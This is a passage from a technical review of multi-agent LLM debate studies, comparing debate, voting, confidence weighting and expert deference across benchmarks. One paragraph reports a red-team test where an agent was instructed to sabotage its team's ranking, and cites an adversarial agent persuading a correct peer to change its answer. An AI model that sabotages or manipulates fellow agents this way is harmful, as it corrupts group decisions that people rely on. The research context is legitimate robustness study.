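Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds of discussion and found it "essentially flat". Qwen's accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.7% on the passage-continuation benchmark, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The series starts after the first exchange, when the agents first see other answers. A comparison with the same models working alone suggests that accuracy changed a lot during that exchange. Qwen's accuracy on the sums was 81.4% alone and 54.0% after one round, and on the word problems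 it was 87.1% and 77.4%. Llama improved from 67.7% to 71.7% on the common-sense questions.

So the first exchange often changed the results, and it made Qwen's much worse on calculation. The paper does not examine this drop. One possible explanation is that agents could write at most 512 tokens, so an agent that first commented on four other solutions may have run out of room before stating its answer.

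The basic theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read each other, but it fails when one starts out better than the rest. Suppose one agent has the numbers 4 and 1, so that it is right 80% of the time, and four others have 2 and 3 and are right 40% of the time. In the first round, 2.4 of the five answers are right on average. The strong agent's expected belief then falls from 80% to 64%, while the others rise from 40% to 44%, and the average stays at 48%. Choi and colleagues prove that the combined belief of unequal agents is also a martingale, provided that all of them read everyone and each agent's numbers add up to the same total, as in this example.

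The total measures how hard an agent is to move. If the strong agent has 40 and 10 instead of 4 and 1, it still starts at 80%, but one round lowers it only to 77%, and the group's average rises to 50.6%. Discussion can therefore help when the agents that know more are also harder to persuade. (In a study covered in the next section, discussion among unequal models did beat averaging their answers.)

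The paper's test of mixed groups used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts that cast the "heterogeneous" agents as a doctor, a programmer, a lawyer and so on. On the word problems, counting votes scored 93.7% and the best discussion scored 89.0%. On the medical questions, discussion led by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. Giving one model different roles doesn't give it different training, so these results are only weak evidence about a group made up of Gemini, GPT-5, Grok and Claude.

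### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested a group that combined two different models. They first ran five published debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, for a total of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The methods differ in the agents' roles, the length of the discussion, and whether a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Each method was limited to about six calls per question.

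The baseline was a single agent told to think step by step. The two most successful debate methods significantly outperformed it in 5 of the 36 combinations, and the least successful did so in none. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome. Repeated sampling was an even stronger baseline. With GPT-4o mini on MMLU, it scored 82.1%, while the five debate methods scored between 67.9% and 80.4%.

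These methods looked good in earlier papers partly because the baseline was weak. With GPT-4o mini, they did better in 34 of 45 comparisons against an agent that answers directly, without writing out its reasoning, but step-by-step reasoning alone raised that model's MMLU score from 65.3% to 80.7%. The stricter comparison is slightly unfair to these methods, because two of the five don't ask their agents to reason step by step, and both improved when Zhang and colleagues added that instruction.

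Some of the methods corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right ones to wrong ones. The more cautious methods did less of both. In one published exchange, the majority answer changed even though the agents had learned only that they disagreed. Three agents were asked to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's responses, the first two switched to "laughter" and the third switched to "pleasure".

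In Zhang and colleagues' mixed group, the program chose at random between GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B each time an agent wrote something. Mixing the models improved the simplest debate method, which averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% with GPT-4o mini in every role and 69.9% with Llama in every role.

The paper compares the mixed discussion's 76.7% with 72.5%, the average of the two models reasoning step by step on their own. But GPT-4o mini, the better of the two, averaged 77.0% by itself, slightly more than the mixed discussion. The discussion's losses were mostly on the two programming benchmarks. On the other seven, where answers can be counted, the discussion averaged 80.0%, compared with 79.0% for one answer from GPT-4o mini and 80.4% for repeated samples from it.

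### Giving right answers more influence

If discussion is neutral because every answer has the same influence, giving correct answers more influence should improve it. To measure the possible gain, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9%, compared with about 71% for ordinary discussion. A real system can't do this, because it would need to know the correct answer. The figure also includes lucky guesses, since an agent that keeps changing its answer will sometimes land on the right one, which is then frozen.

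Two other rules need no answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if the previous round's majority agreed with it. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round average to about 76.3%, just under the 76.9% from a single vote on the first answers.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, used the agents' confidence instead. Each agent gives a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer, and the others should pay more attention to confident answers. In the counting model, each answer then adds its confidence rather than 1. In the earlier example of five agents with 3 and 2, if right answers have a weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5, one round raises the expected belief from 60% to about 64%. If the weights are reversed, it falls to about 56%. Weighting by confidence therefore helps only if right answers tend to come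 with more confidence than wrong ones, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. For this reason, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the models to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to use other agents' scores.

Their other change is to start from more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking five that include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five from 79% to 91%. The accompanying proof is less informative than it sounds, because it assumes that a discussion with more distinct starting answers is at least as likely to succeed. In their data on ordinary discussion, initial diversity was barely correlated with the gain from discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

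Together, the two changes beat a majority vote on all eight test sets with both models. The average rose from 72.6% to 75.1% with Qwen and from 68.1% to 70.6% with Llama. Ordinary discussion scored 69.1% with Qwen and 66.5% with Llama. The varied start alone, which needs no training, accounts for about 1.2 points of the gain with Qwen and 0.9 points with Llama.

The comparison gives the new method two advantages. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on four of the benchmarks but don't report how well the trained models do in a simple vote. The varied start also draws ten answers, while the vote appears to use five. Training the models to pick the best answer from a discussion, with no reward for accurate confidence, gave 73.1% and 69.3%, so the confidence scores seem to add between one and two points.

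In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models for the discussion itself. They extend the counting model with a term for what an agent works out by examining the arguments, which they call private critique. The critique adds a fixed weight *m* to the agent's numbers. Let δ be the amount by which the critique favors the right answer beyond the agent's present belief, *S* the current total of the numbers, and *n* the number of answers the agent reads. The expected belief then rises in each round by

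$$\frac{\delta}{S + m + n}$$

With 3 and 2 as before, if the critique adds a weight of 1, with 80% of it on the right answer, then δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the first round adds 0.2/11, or 1.8 points. The total has grown from 5 to 11, so even with the same δ the second round adds only 1.2 points. The agents' answers also become more alike as they read the same material, which weakens the final vote. Liu, Chen and colleagues give this as the reason discussion often peaks after a round or two and then declines.

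To raise δ, they had a model solve a mathematics problem several times, showed it two of its own solutions with different answers, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer after reading both. They tested Qwen3-8B-Base on a general set of problems and three sets from American competitions. After ordinary training, five agents scored 54.2% by vote and 53.6% after one round of discussion. After the debate training, they scored 56.7% by vote and 61.6% after discussion. This is good evidence that a model can learn to benefit from reading other solutions.

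Liu and colleagues do not show that discussion is the best use of the calls, because they do not compare it with a vote on an equal budget. A plain vote by the same trained model averaged 65.0%, with 32 samples per competition problem and four per general problem. The discussion used ten answers per problem, and they do not report a vote over ten.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, keep the discussion but use it only when it seems likely to help. They start from two theoretical results that appear to conflict, the martingale and a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. In Hu and colleagues' model, agents judge how well each response fits, so one good response can persuade the other agents. Yoa, Sim and colleagues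 conclude that agents should discuss a question when the first answer is doubtful and another agent may be able to correct it.

In their system, a leader first answers alone. The program accepts the answer if the leader assigned high enough probabilities to its tokens. Otherwise, a second agent criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still too low, another agent offers hints, and after that an agent in the role of a senior expert may step in. The helpers must not give the final answer themselves.

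On GPQA-Diamond, the system scored 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for a vote among seven samples and 62.1% for three agents that always debated. Its lead over the vote is only about five questions out of 198. The evidence that it saves tokens is more convincing. On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2% with about 1,100 tokens per problem. The vote scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and the constant debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. Running the whole system five times and taking a vote used about as many tokens as the seven-sample vote and scored 88.0%.

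The confidence test that decides whether agents discuss an answer can't catch confident mistakes. In the calibration data of Yoa and colleagues, answers in the most confident group were right 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong but skipped discussion. Forcing a discussion rarely helped, since all the agents ran on the same model and tended to miss the same errors as the leader. A different model might be better at noticing these errors, but Yoa and colleagues did not test one.

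### Three models on prediction markets

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used three different models to rule on whether events that people had bet on in a prediction market had happened. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and a small OpenAI model (GPT-5 nano according to the text, GPT-4o according to the tables). They ruled on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the market Kalshi, such as whether a certain actor had hosted a television show. All three received the same search results.

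DeepSeek was the best single model, with 82.42%. A majority vote scored 82.93%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence scored 83.43%. In a separate run, the models answered, read each other's anonymized answers and reasons, and could then revise their answers. The group's final score was 76.11%, lower than any individual model's score.

The weighted vote answered 12 more questions correctly than DeepSeek. Kota calls this lead statistically significant but reports no test of it. The published error rates imply that the other two models outvoted DeepSeek on 44 questions, and that they were right on 25 and wrong on 19. Weighting by confidence changed the result on only eight questions. The p-value for the weighted vote against DeepSeek must therefore be between about 0.07 and 0.13, which is at most suggestive evidence that the group beat its best member.

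Kota blames the low score after discussion on models that were confident but wrong and talked others out of correct answers. An agent can check an arithmetic argument line by line, but deciding whether an ambiguous news report satisfies the rules of a bet takes interpretation, so a well-written wrong argument may look as good as a right one. Discussion hurt the OpenAI model's results most, and this was the model whose errors overlapped least with the others' errors. It gave up 26 correct answers and corrected 16 wrong ones.

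This did happen, but it explains almost none of the loss. The three models gave 3,567 answers in the discussion run and changed only 88 of them. They changed 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. Undoing these changes gives their accuracy just before they read each other:

| | Independent run | Discussion run, first answers | Discussion run, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
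| OpenAI model | 82.3 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.2 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

The models were already five to seven points worse before the discussion began. The two runs should have been identical up to that point, and the paper doesn't explain why they weren't. Different prompts are one possible cause. The discussion itself had almost no net effect, as the martingale argument predicts, even though three different models read each other's reasons.

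Agreement among the models was more useful than the vote. In the independent run, all three gave the same answer to 978 questions, or 82%, and were right on 88.3% of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota then selected the unanimous answers with an average stated confidence above 0.91, the median for the whole set. These made up 47% of the questions, and 97.87% were right. Of the unanimous answers with lower confidence, 75.4% were right.

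DeepSeek, the best member, gave the same answers to those questions, so the 97.87% is not an improvement on it. The benefit of asking three models is knowing which answers to trust, so that a market could settle about half of its questions automatically and send the rest to people. Kota does not test whether DeepSeek's own confidence would have identified the reliable answers equally well with a third of the calls. The threshold of 0.91 also comes from the same questions that produced the score.

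Agreement was a much weaker sign of a right answer when it formed during the discussion. On 58 questions, the models disagreed at first but all gave the same answer after reading each other's responses, and that answer was right 56.9% of the time. On the 129 questions where they never agreed, the result was right 52.7% of the time. Anyone using agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore record the models' answers before they see each other's.

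## Teams in which one model is better than the rest

A team of different models usually has a strongest member. Discussion could help such a team in a way that counting votes can't, because members with wrong answers might recognize a better argument and adopt it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. For each of five benchmarks, they picked four models of deliberately unequal ability. Each model answered alone, all four talked for four rounds without assigned roles, and then each answered again. The most common final answer became the team's answer.

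### Four models on five benchmarks

The researchers used 100 questions from each benchmark. Three of the benchmarks are new here. SimpleQA has short factual questions, HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has very hard questions from many fields, and MATH-500 has competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | HLE | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 77.3 | 67.3 | 38.3 | 17.6 | 51.0 |
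| Count of independent answers | 83.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 |
| Team after discussion | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Team told whom to trust on each question | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| Oracle accuracy | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues write that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. "Best member" here means whichever model was right on each question, so these figures compare the team with an oracle. On HLE, the team scored 19.5 points below the oracle's 47.5%, a relative loss of 41.1%, but only one point below GPT-5, the best single model on that benchmark. The team scored 0.5, 2, 1 and 1 points lower than the best single model on the first four benchmarks, and 10.5 points lower on MATH-500.

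GPT-5 got 29% of the HLE questions right, and at least one of the other three models was right on another 18.5%. The team scored far below the oracle, so it made little use of this extra knowledge. Its score was close to GPT-5's, so a user who asked only GPT-5 would have done about as well, with one model call instead of at least 24.

With 100 questions per benchmark, a gap of one or two points is only one or two questions and could easily be luck. The MATH-500 loss is more likely to be real. Two of that team's members were right less than 40% of the time. Even so, the loss would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the team and its best member, GPT-4o mini, differed in correctness on no more than about 20 questions. Two other kinds of discussion came much closer to GPT-4o mini's 73.5%. A team whose members could abstain in any round scored 71%, and one whose members only read each other's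 answers and revised their own scored 70%.

Discussion scored higher than counting votes on all five benchmarks, raising the average from 55.0% to 60.8%. Choi and colleagues found the opposite with copies of one model. The difference was largest on HLE, where discussion doubled the score. The three weaker models were right 15% of the time or less there, so a correct answer from GPT-5 would rarely have had a second vote. In the discussion, the other models could switch to GPT-5's answer. The result fits the version of the counting model in which more accurate members are also less likely to change their answers.

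### Telling the team whom to trust

In another condition, the researchers told the team which member was the expert on each question. The researchers used the answer key to choose a member whose first answer was right, or the strongest model overall if every first answer was wrong. With this help, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points.

No real user could give such help, but the result separates two possible causes of failure. A team may not know which member to trust, or it may know and still not follow that member. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the second is the main problem, but their benchmark results suggest that the first matters slightly more. Naming the expert raised the average from 60.8% to 68.0%, a gain of 7.2 points, and left the team 5.9 points below the oracle. They also write that teams lost up to 41.1% "even when told who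 the expert is", but that figure comes from teams that were not told. For teams that were told, the relative loss was 3.7% to 24.2%.

The evidence for their conclusion is much stronger in three ranking tasks from psychology. In two of these, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The researchers gave only one of the four team members the information needed for a good ranking. Each team consisted of four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o mini, or two of each. A ranking's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its correct position.

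| | One expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the two survival tasks. It helped in the election task, where the team without a named expert did worse than a random ranking, which would have an average error of 5. The researchers had designed that task so that the information all members had in common pointed to the wrong candidate. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so the discussion itself did not make the rankings worse.

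The teams failed to follow the expert even though the prompt told them to start from its complete ranking and to change a position only for a specific reason. Pappu and colleagues then used software to search for a more effective prompt for the Moon task. The prompt it found told members to copy the expert's ranking exactly unless they had very strong grounds to change it. This prompt reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 in that test. By contrast, psychologists have found that human teams match their best member once they know who it is.

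### What averaging does to an expert's answer

To find out why, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations per task, each of which had a named expert. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. In one conversation about the Moon, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled the temperature. Another member called these points valid and then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

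The table shows how the frequency of each of four behaviors correlated with how much the team's error exceeded its expert's. A positive number means teams did worse when the behavior was more common.

| | Moon | Yacht | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Others propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert keeps its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
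| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

In the Moon and election tasks, teams did worse when members averaged the expert's view with their own and better when they adopted it. None of the correlations in the yacht task is statistically significant. The correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, because a team whose members start far from the expert's ranking has more to compromise about and might have done badly anyway.

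There is a simple mathematical reason why averaging could do this damage. Suppose that the expert's mean squared error is σ<sub>e</sub>² and that each of the other *n* − 1 members has a mean squared error of σ<sub>o</sub>². None of them is biased on average, the others' errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, and the expert's errors are independent of theirs. If all *n* count equally, the average has a mean squared error of

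$$\frac{\sigma_e^2 + (n-1)\,\sigma_o^2\,[1 + (n-2)\,r]}{n^2}$$

Suppose the expert's mean squared error is 1 and every other member's is 4. If all the errors are independent, averaging the expert with one other member gives 1.25, which is worse than the expert alone. A team of four gets 0.81 and a team of eight gets 0.45, so a large enough team does better than its expert. If the weaker members' errors instead have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a team of four gets 1.56 and a team of eight gets 1.77, and each added member makes the result worse. Adding members helps cancel out independent errors but gives more weight to any error the weaker members share.

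Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight on the ranking tasks and found that larger teams did worse. The correlation between team size and extra error ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 and was significant in all three tasks, with or without a named expert. Most of the weaker members in their teams were copies of the same model, so they probably shared many errors.

A team of unequal members can still do better than its best member if it weights them properly. In the pair above, giving the expert 80% of the weight lowers the error to 0.8, below the expert's own. Some human pairs seem to do this by telling each other how sure they are. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* describes a visual detection task in which pairs did better than their better member only if the weaker partner had at least 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

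The teams stayed close to their best member on four of the benchmarks but fell far behind their expert on the ranking tasks. This may be because team members can compromise by averaging their rankings, but can't average two options on a multiple-choice question. The researchers labeled only conversations about the ranking tasks, so they have no direct evidence of what went wrong on MATH-500.

When a question has one right answer, weaker models can persuade a stronger one to abandon it. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models acted as judges, and Qwen3-4B was right 87.8% of the time alone. The best group that combined it with two weaker models was right 84.5% of the time after discussion. Wynn and Satija (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that discussion can lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones.

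The habit of compromising also limits the damage a bad member can do. Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking for the Moon or yacht task and told it to make the team fail. The teams' rankings became only slightly worse. When four members' rankings are averaged equally, a saboteur has a quarter of the influence, just as an expert does. The test had only three runs per condition, and the saboteur was no more capable than its teammates. In an example from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a more capable adversary persuaded an agent even though its four other peers were right.

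### Three small models in a chat room

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, obtained more favorable results with tasks whose answers can be averaged. They used one small model from each of three developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone several times. Groups of three then tried to agree on an answer in a simulated chat room, writing messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. Members saw each other's first answers only if a member stated them in the chat.

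In the first task, the models looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. The true numbers ranged from 38 to 589. The error was the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true number, so being wrong by a factor of two counted the same for small and large numbers. The average of a group's three first estimates had an error of 0.195, and the number the group agreed on had an error of 0.164. These errors mean the estimates were typically off by factors of about 2.8 and 2.5, so even the better estimates were poor. Models that saw each other's numbers but did not talk improved less.

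In the second task, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted half of them for oral presentation and rejected the other half. The groups' agreed ratings matched the conference's decisions better than the average of their members' first ratings did.

For the third, the models forecast the 2026 football World Cup before each round, estimating each team's chance of winning its group and later its knockout match. The researchers scored the probability given to the betting market's favorite in each of 44 events. Calculated from the probabilities in their appendix, the mean squared error was 0.184 for the average of the independent forecasts, 0.176 for the groups' agreed forecasts and 0.165 for the market. Part of the gain from discussion came from greater confidence. The favorites won 80% of the events, but the models had given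 them an average chance of only 63%, which rose to 64% after discussion. Raising every forecast by the same amount as discussion did, but without the discussion, would have produced about half of the gain.

Discussion also beat averaging in a fourth study, on monitoring AI agents. For the jars and the papers, the researchers tested groups of three copies of the same model. Discussion did not improve these groups' results with any of the models.

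Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, found a similar pattern with larger models. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 202 questions from a forecasting tournament and let them read each other's forecasts once. When all three had the same background information, discussion lowered the mixed group's log loss from 0.501 to 0.481. Log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened. Groups made up of copies of a single model did not improve. The mixed group cannot be fairly compared with its best member, because the copies of each model answered a different third of the questions.

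Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the mixed group with its best model, and that model's own answers, averaged without discussion, beat the group in all three tasks. The best model was Gemini for the jars and the World Cup, and Claude for the papers. The published p-value for the jars (0.00061) implies that Gemini beat the group on 12 or 13 of the 14 photographs. Discussion improved the group's answers, but not enough to make up for its weaker members.

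### Finding the best model or using the group

Like Tian and colleagues, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that a group is useful because nobody has to know beforehand which model is best. In their studies, the best model changed from task to task. On the jars and the papers, the mixed group beat all but the best of the three models, so a user who picked one at random would have had a two-in-three chance of doing worse than the group.

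In the benchmark results of Pappu and colleagues, the team averaged 60.8%. Choosing the best model on every benchmark would give an average of 63.8%, and always choosing the second best would give 53.1%. A user who always picks one of these two would therefore have to pick the best about 72% of the time to match the team.

A small sample of one's own questions with known answers would often be enough to identify the best model. If the models' errors are independent, the best model would outscore the second best on 50 labeled questions about 95% of the time for SimpleQA, HLE and MATH-500, and about 80% of the time for MMLU-Pro. The top two models on GPQA-Diamond were too close for 50 questions to separate them reliably, but choosing the wrong one would lower the score by only two points. Choosing a model this way would give an average score of roughly 63% across the five benchmarks. Nearly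 all of its advantage over the team comes from MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks, the chosen model and the team would score about the same, but the team would need many times more calls.

How many labeled examples it takes to show that one model beats the group depends on how large and how consistent its lead is. Let *d* be the average difference in error divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The sample-size formula applied earlier to the GPQA-Diamond lead of Tian and colleagues' group then becomes

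$$N \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues report values of 1.31 for Gemini on the jars, 0.38 for Claude on the papers and 0.31 for Gemini on the World Cup. At these values, identifying the best model would take about 5 photographs, 54 papers and 82 events. Someone with many jars to estimate could have found the best model by counting the disks in a few of them. For the World Cup, the user would have needed more events than the researchers scored in the tournament, although results from earlier competitions might have helped. The claim that nobody can identify the best model beforehand is therefore plausible for the forecasts but not for the jars.

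When labels are expensive, choosing carefully which questions to label reduces the number needed to find the best model. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first treats every candidate model as equally likely to be the best. All candidates answer all the questions, so the method does not save model calls. The program then picks the question on which the most promising candidates disagree most, a person supplies the correct answer, and the program updates its estimate of which model is best. Across 23 datasets, this took between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method.

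Their experiments also show roughly how much a wrong choice can lower the score. With enough labels to find the best model in 80% of trials, the chosen model's score on GPQA was within 1.8% of the best in 95% of trials. On MuSR the figure was 9.7%, so a wrong choice there could lower the score much more. For questions that arrive one at a time, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, decide whether each one is worth labeling as it comes in. This reduced the number of labels by up to 72%, and it lets a user start working before the choice of model is final.

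A labeled sample can also be used to choose the best few models instead of a single one. For human judges with a known record, Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* recommends averaging only the top few. With three or four language models, this would mean dropping the weakest one or two and letting the rest vote or talk. The same questions could then be used to test whether the smaller group beats its best member. Neither Pappu and colleagues nor Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried this.

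## Three open-weight models that score each other over several rounds

Tian and colleagues and Pappu and colleagues built groups that came close to their best members without clearly beating them. *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), first published in January and heavily revised in October, reports larger leads. It describes two groups of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The group of smaller models consists of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, and the group of larger models has Qwen3-Next-80B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

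Both groups took the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The smaller group also tried 344 problems from the hard part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but could not run the code it wrote.

### How a round works

In each round, every model writes an answer, then reads the other two answers, rates each from 0 to 100 and gives its reasons. The highest-rated answer is the group's answer for that round. In the next round, each model sees the start of every previous answer, the ratings, and the criticisms of its own answer, and then writes a new answer. The models appear under invented first names. The smaller group ran for seven rounds and the larger for eight.

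All three models write their first answers without seeing each other's work, unlike the agents in Tian and colleagues' protocol. No model rates its own answer, which rules out self-votes like those GPT-5 cast 81% of the time under that protocol.

Each model has a budget of 100 points. If its ratings *v<sub>i</sub>* add up to more than 100, the program scales them down to that total. It then takes a square root, so the mark that one model gives to answer *i* is

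$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{v_i}{\max\left(100, \sum_k v_k\right)}}$$

A split of 81 and 19 points gives marks of 0.9 and 0.44. An even split gives each answer 0.71, and 100 points on one answer gives marks of 1 and 0. An answer's score is the average of the marks it receives.

The rule comes from quadratic voting, in which the number of points needed to cast votes for one option is the square of the number of votes. Nine votes take 81 points, and a tenth would take another 19. Those 19 points could instead give the other answer more than four votes, so putting every point on a favorite yields fewer total votes than splitting the points between the two answers.

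Taking square roots of the scores helps a model that is alone in being right. Suppose the other two models share a wrong answer, and the right model gives them no points. Each wrong model splits its 100 points between the other wrong model and the right one. With plain averages, the right model needs more than 33 points from each of them to win. With square roots it needs more than 20, because at 20 points its two scores of √0.2 add up to the single √0.8 that each wrong model receives.

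A real example in the paper asks for the sum of all positive integers *n* for which *n* + 2 divides 3(*n* + 3)(*n*² + 9). Dividing by *n* + 2 leaves a remainder of 39, so *n* + 2 must be 3, 13 or 39, and the sum is 1 + 11 + 37 = 49. GPT-OSS and Qwen got this right. Gemma lost the factor of 3, so it used a remainder of 13 instead of 39 and answered 11. The marks were as follows.

| | For GPT-OSS (49) | For Qwen (49) | For Gemma (11) |
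|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-OSS | – | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| From Qwen | 1.00 | – | 0.00 |
| From Gemma | 0.71 | 0.71 | – |

GPT-OSS won the round. Both of the others had told Gemma about the missing factor, and in the second round it answered 49.

### When the group stops

Pecerskis and Smirnovs use the marks to decide when more rounds are unnecessary. They add up all the marks in a round and divide by the highest possible total:

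$$C(t) = \frac{\sum_j \sum_i s_{ji}}{\sum_j \sqrt{n_j}}$$

Here *s<sub>ji</sub>* is the mark that model *j* gives to answer *i*, and *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number of answers it rates. With two answers to rate, a model contributes most when it spends its whole budget and splits it evenly. If it gives a share *a* to one answer and 1 − *a* to the other, then

$$\left(\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{1-a}\right)^2 = 1 + 2\sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

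which is largest when *a* is one half. The marks then add up to √2, or about 1.41. An 81–19 split gives 1.34, and a 100–0 split gives 1. In the example, the six marks add up to 3.72 out of a possible 4.24, so *C* is 0.88.

The idea is that a model rates both of its peers equally and highly when it finds nothing wrong with either. The program multiplies *C* by the ratio of that round's expected accuracy to the expected peak accuracy, so stopping early requires stronger agreement. It stops when the product reaches 0.9 on AIME or 0.7 on LiveCodeBench.

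*C* measures equal ratings rather than equal answers, so a model that gives 50 points to each of two contradictory answers also contributes the maximum. *C* still helps distinguish problems the smaller group got right from those it got wrong. When one of each was compared, *C* after the second round was higher for the problem it got right about 80% of the time. Sending the 32% of AIME attempts with the weakest agreement to the larger group would have raised accuracy from 80.0% to 87.2%, compared with 83.2% for sending the same share at random.

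All the runs continued to the last round. The researchers applied the stopping rule afterwards to the recorded marks, with a different threshold for each benchmark. This could have inflated the results, but the groups' scores in the last round are nearly the same as at the stopping point.

### A formula for accuracy over time

The expected accuracy in round *t* comes from this formula:

$$A(t) = 1 - (1-p_g)\,e^{-\Lambda (p_v-p_g)(t-1)} - \beta (t-1)^2$$

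The group's accuracy in the first round is *p<sub>g</sub>*, so 1 − *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share of problems it initially gets wrong. In the second term, this share shrinks by a constant proportion each round as the models correct mistakes. That proportion depends on *p<sub>v</sub>*, which is how often the models judge each other's answers correctly, and on Λ, which describes how efficiently the group turns good judgments into better answers. The last term is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows with the square of the number of rounds. The researchers measured *p<sub>g</sub>* and *p<sub>v</sub>* and chose Λ and β to fit the results.

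On LiveCodeBench, *p<sub>g</sub>* is 0.619, *p<sub>v</sub>* is 0.633, Λ is 10.2 and β is 0.0039. From the first round to the second, corrected errors add 5.1 points and 0.4 points are lost. From the fifth to the sixth, the gain is 2.9 points and the loss is 3.5, so accuracy starts to fall. The formula gives 61.9% in the first round, 72.2% in the fifth and 69.8% in the seventh, compared with measured scores of 61.9%, 71.8% and 70.9%.

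The formula predicts improvement only if *p<sub>v</sub>* is greater than *p<sub>g</sub>*, meaning the models judge answers better than the group generates them. If the two are equal, the second term never shrinks and accuracy can only fall. Pecerskis and Smirnovs suggest measuring both values on a few labeled problems before using a group.

This would be a crude test. The gap between *p<sub>v</sub>* and *p<sub>g</sub>* was only 0.01 to 0.04 in the runs, so a small error in measuring either could reverse the prediction. Overall grading accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most answers are right. Qwen3-Next-80B graded 92% of the larger group's answers correctly but approved 38% of the wrong ones.

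The researchers call the late decline "context fatigue". Each model's notes grow from round to round, and old mistakes and disagreements increasingly interfere with its output. The researchers justify the square by noting that a language model's computation grows with the square of its text length, but this doesn't imply that errors grow in the same way.

The instructions may also contribute. From the second round on, they tell every model to "Innovate or Refine" rather than simply repeat the previous winner, which is bad advice when the previous winner is right. In the January version, Pecerskis and Smirnovs describe groups that had a working program in the third round and broke it in the fourth by trying to improve it.

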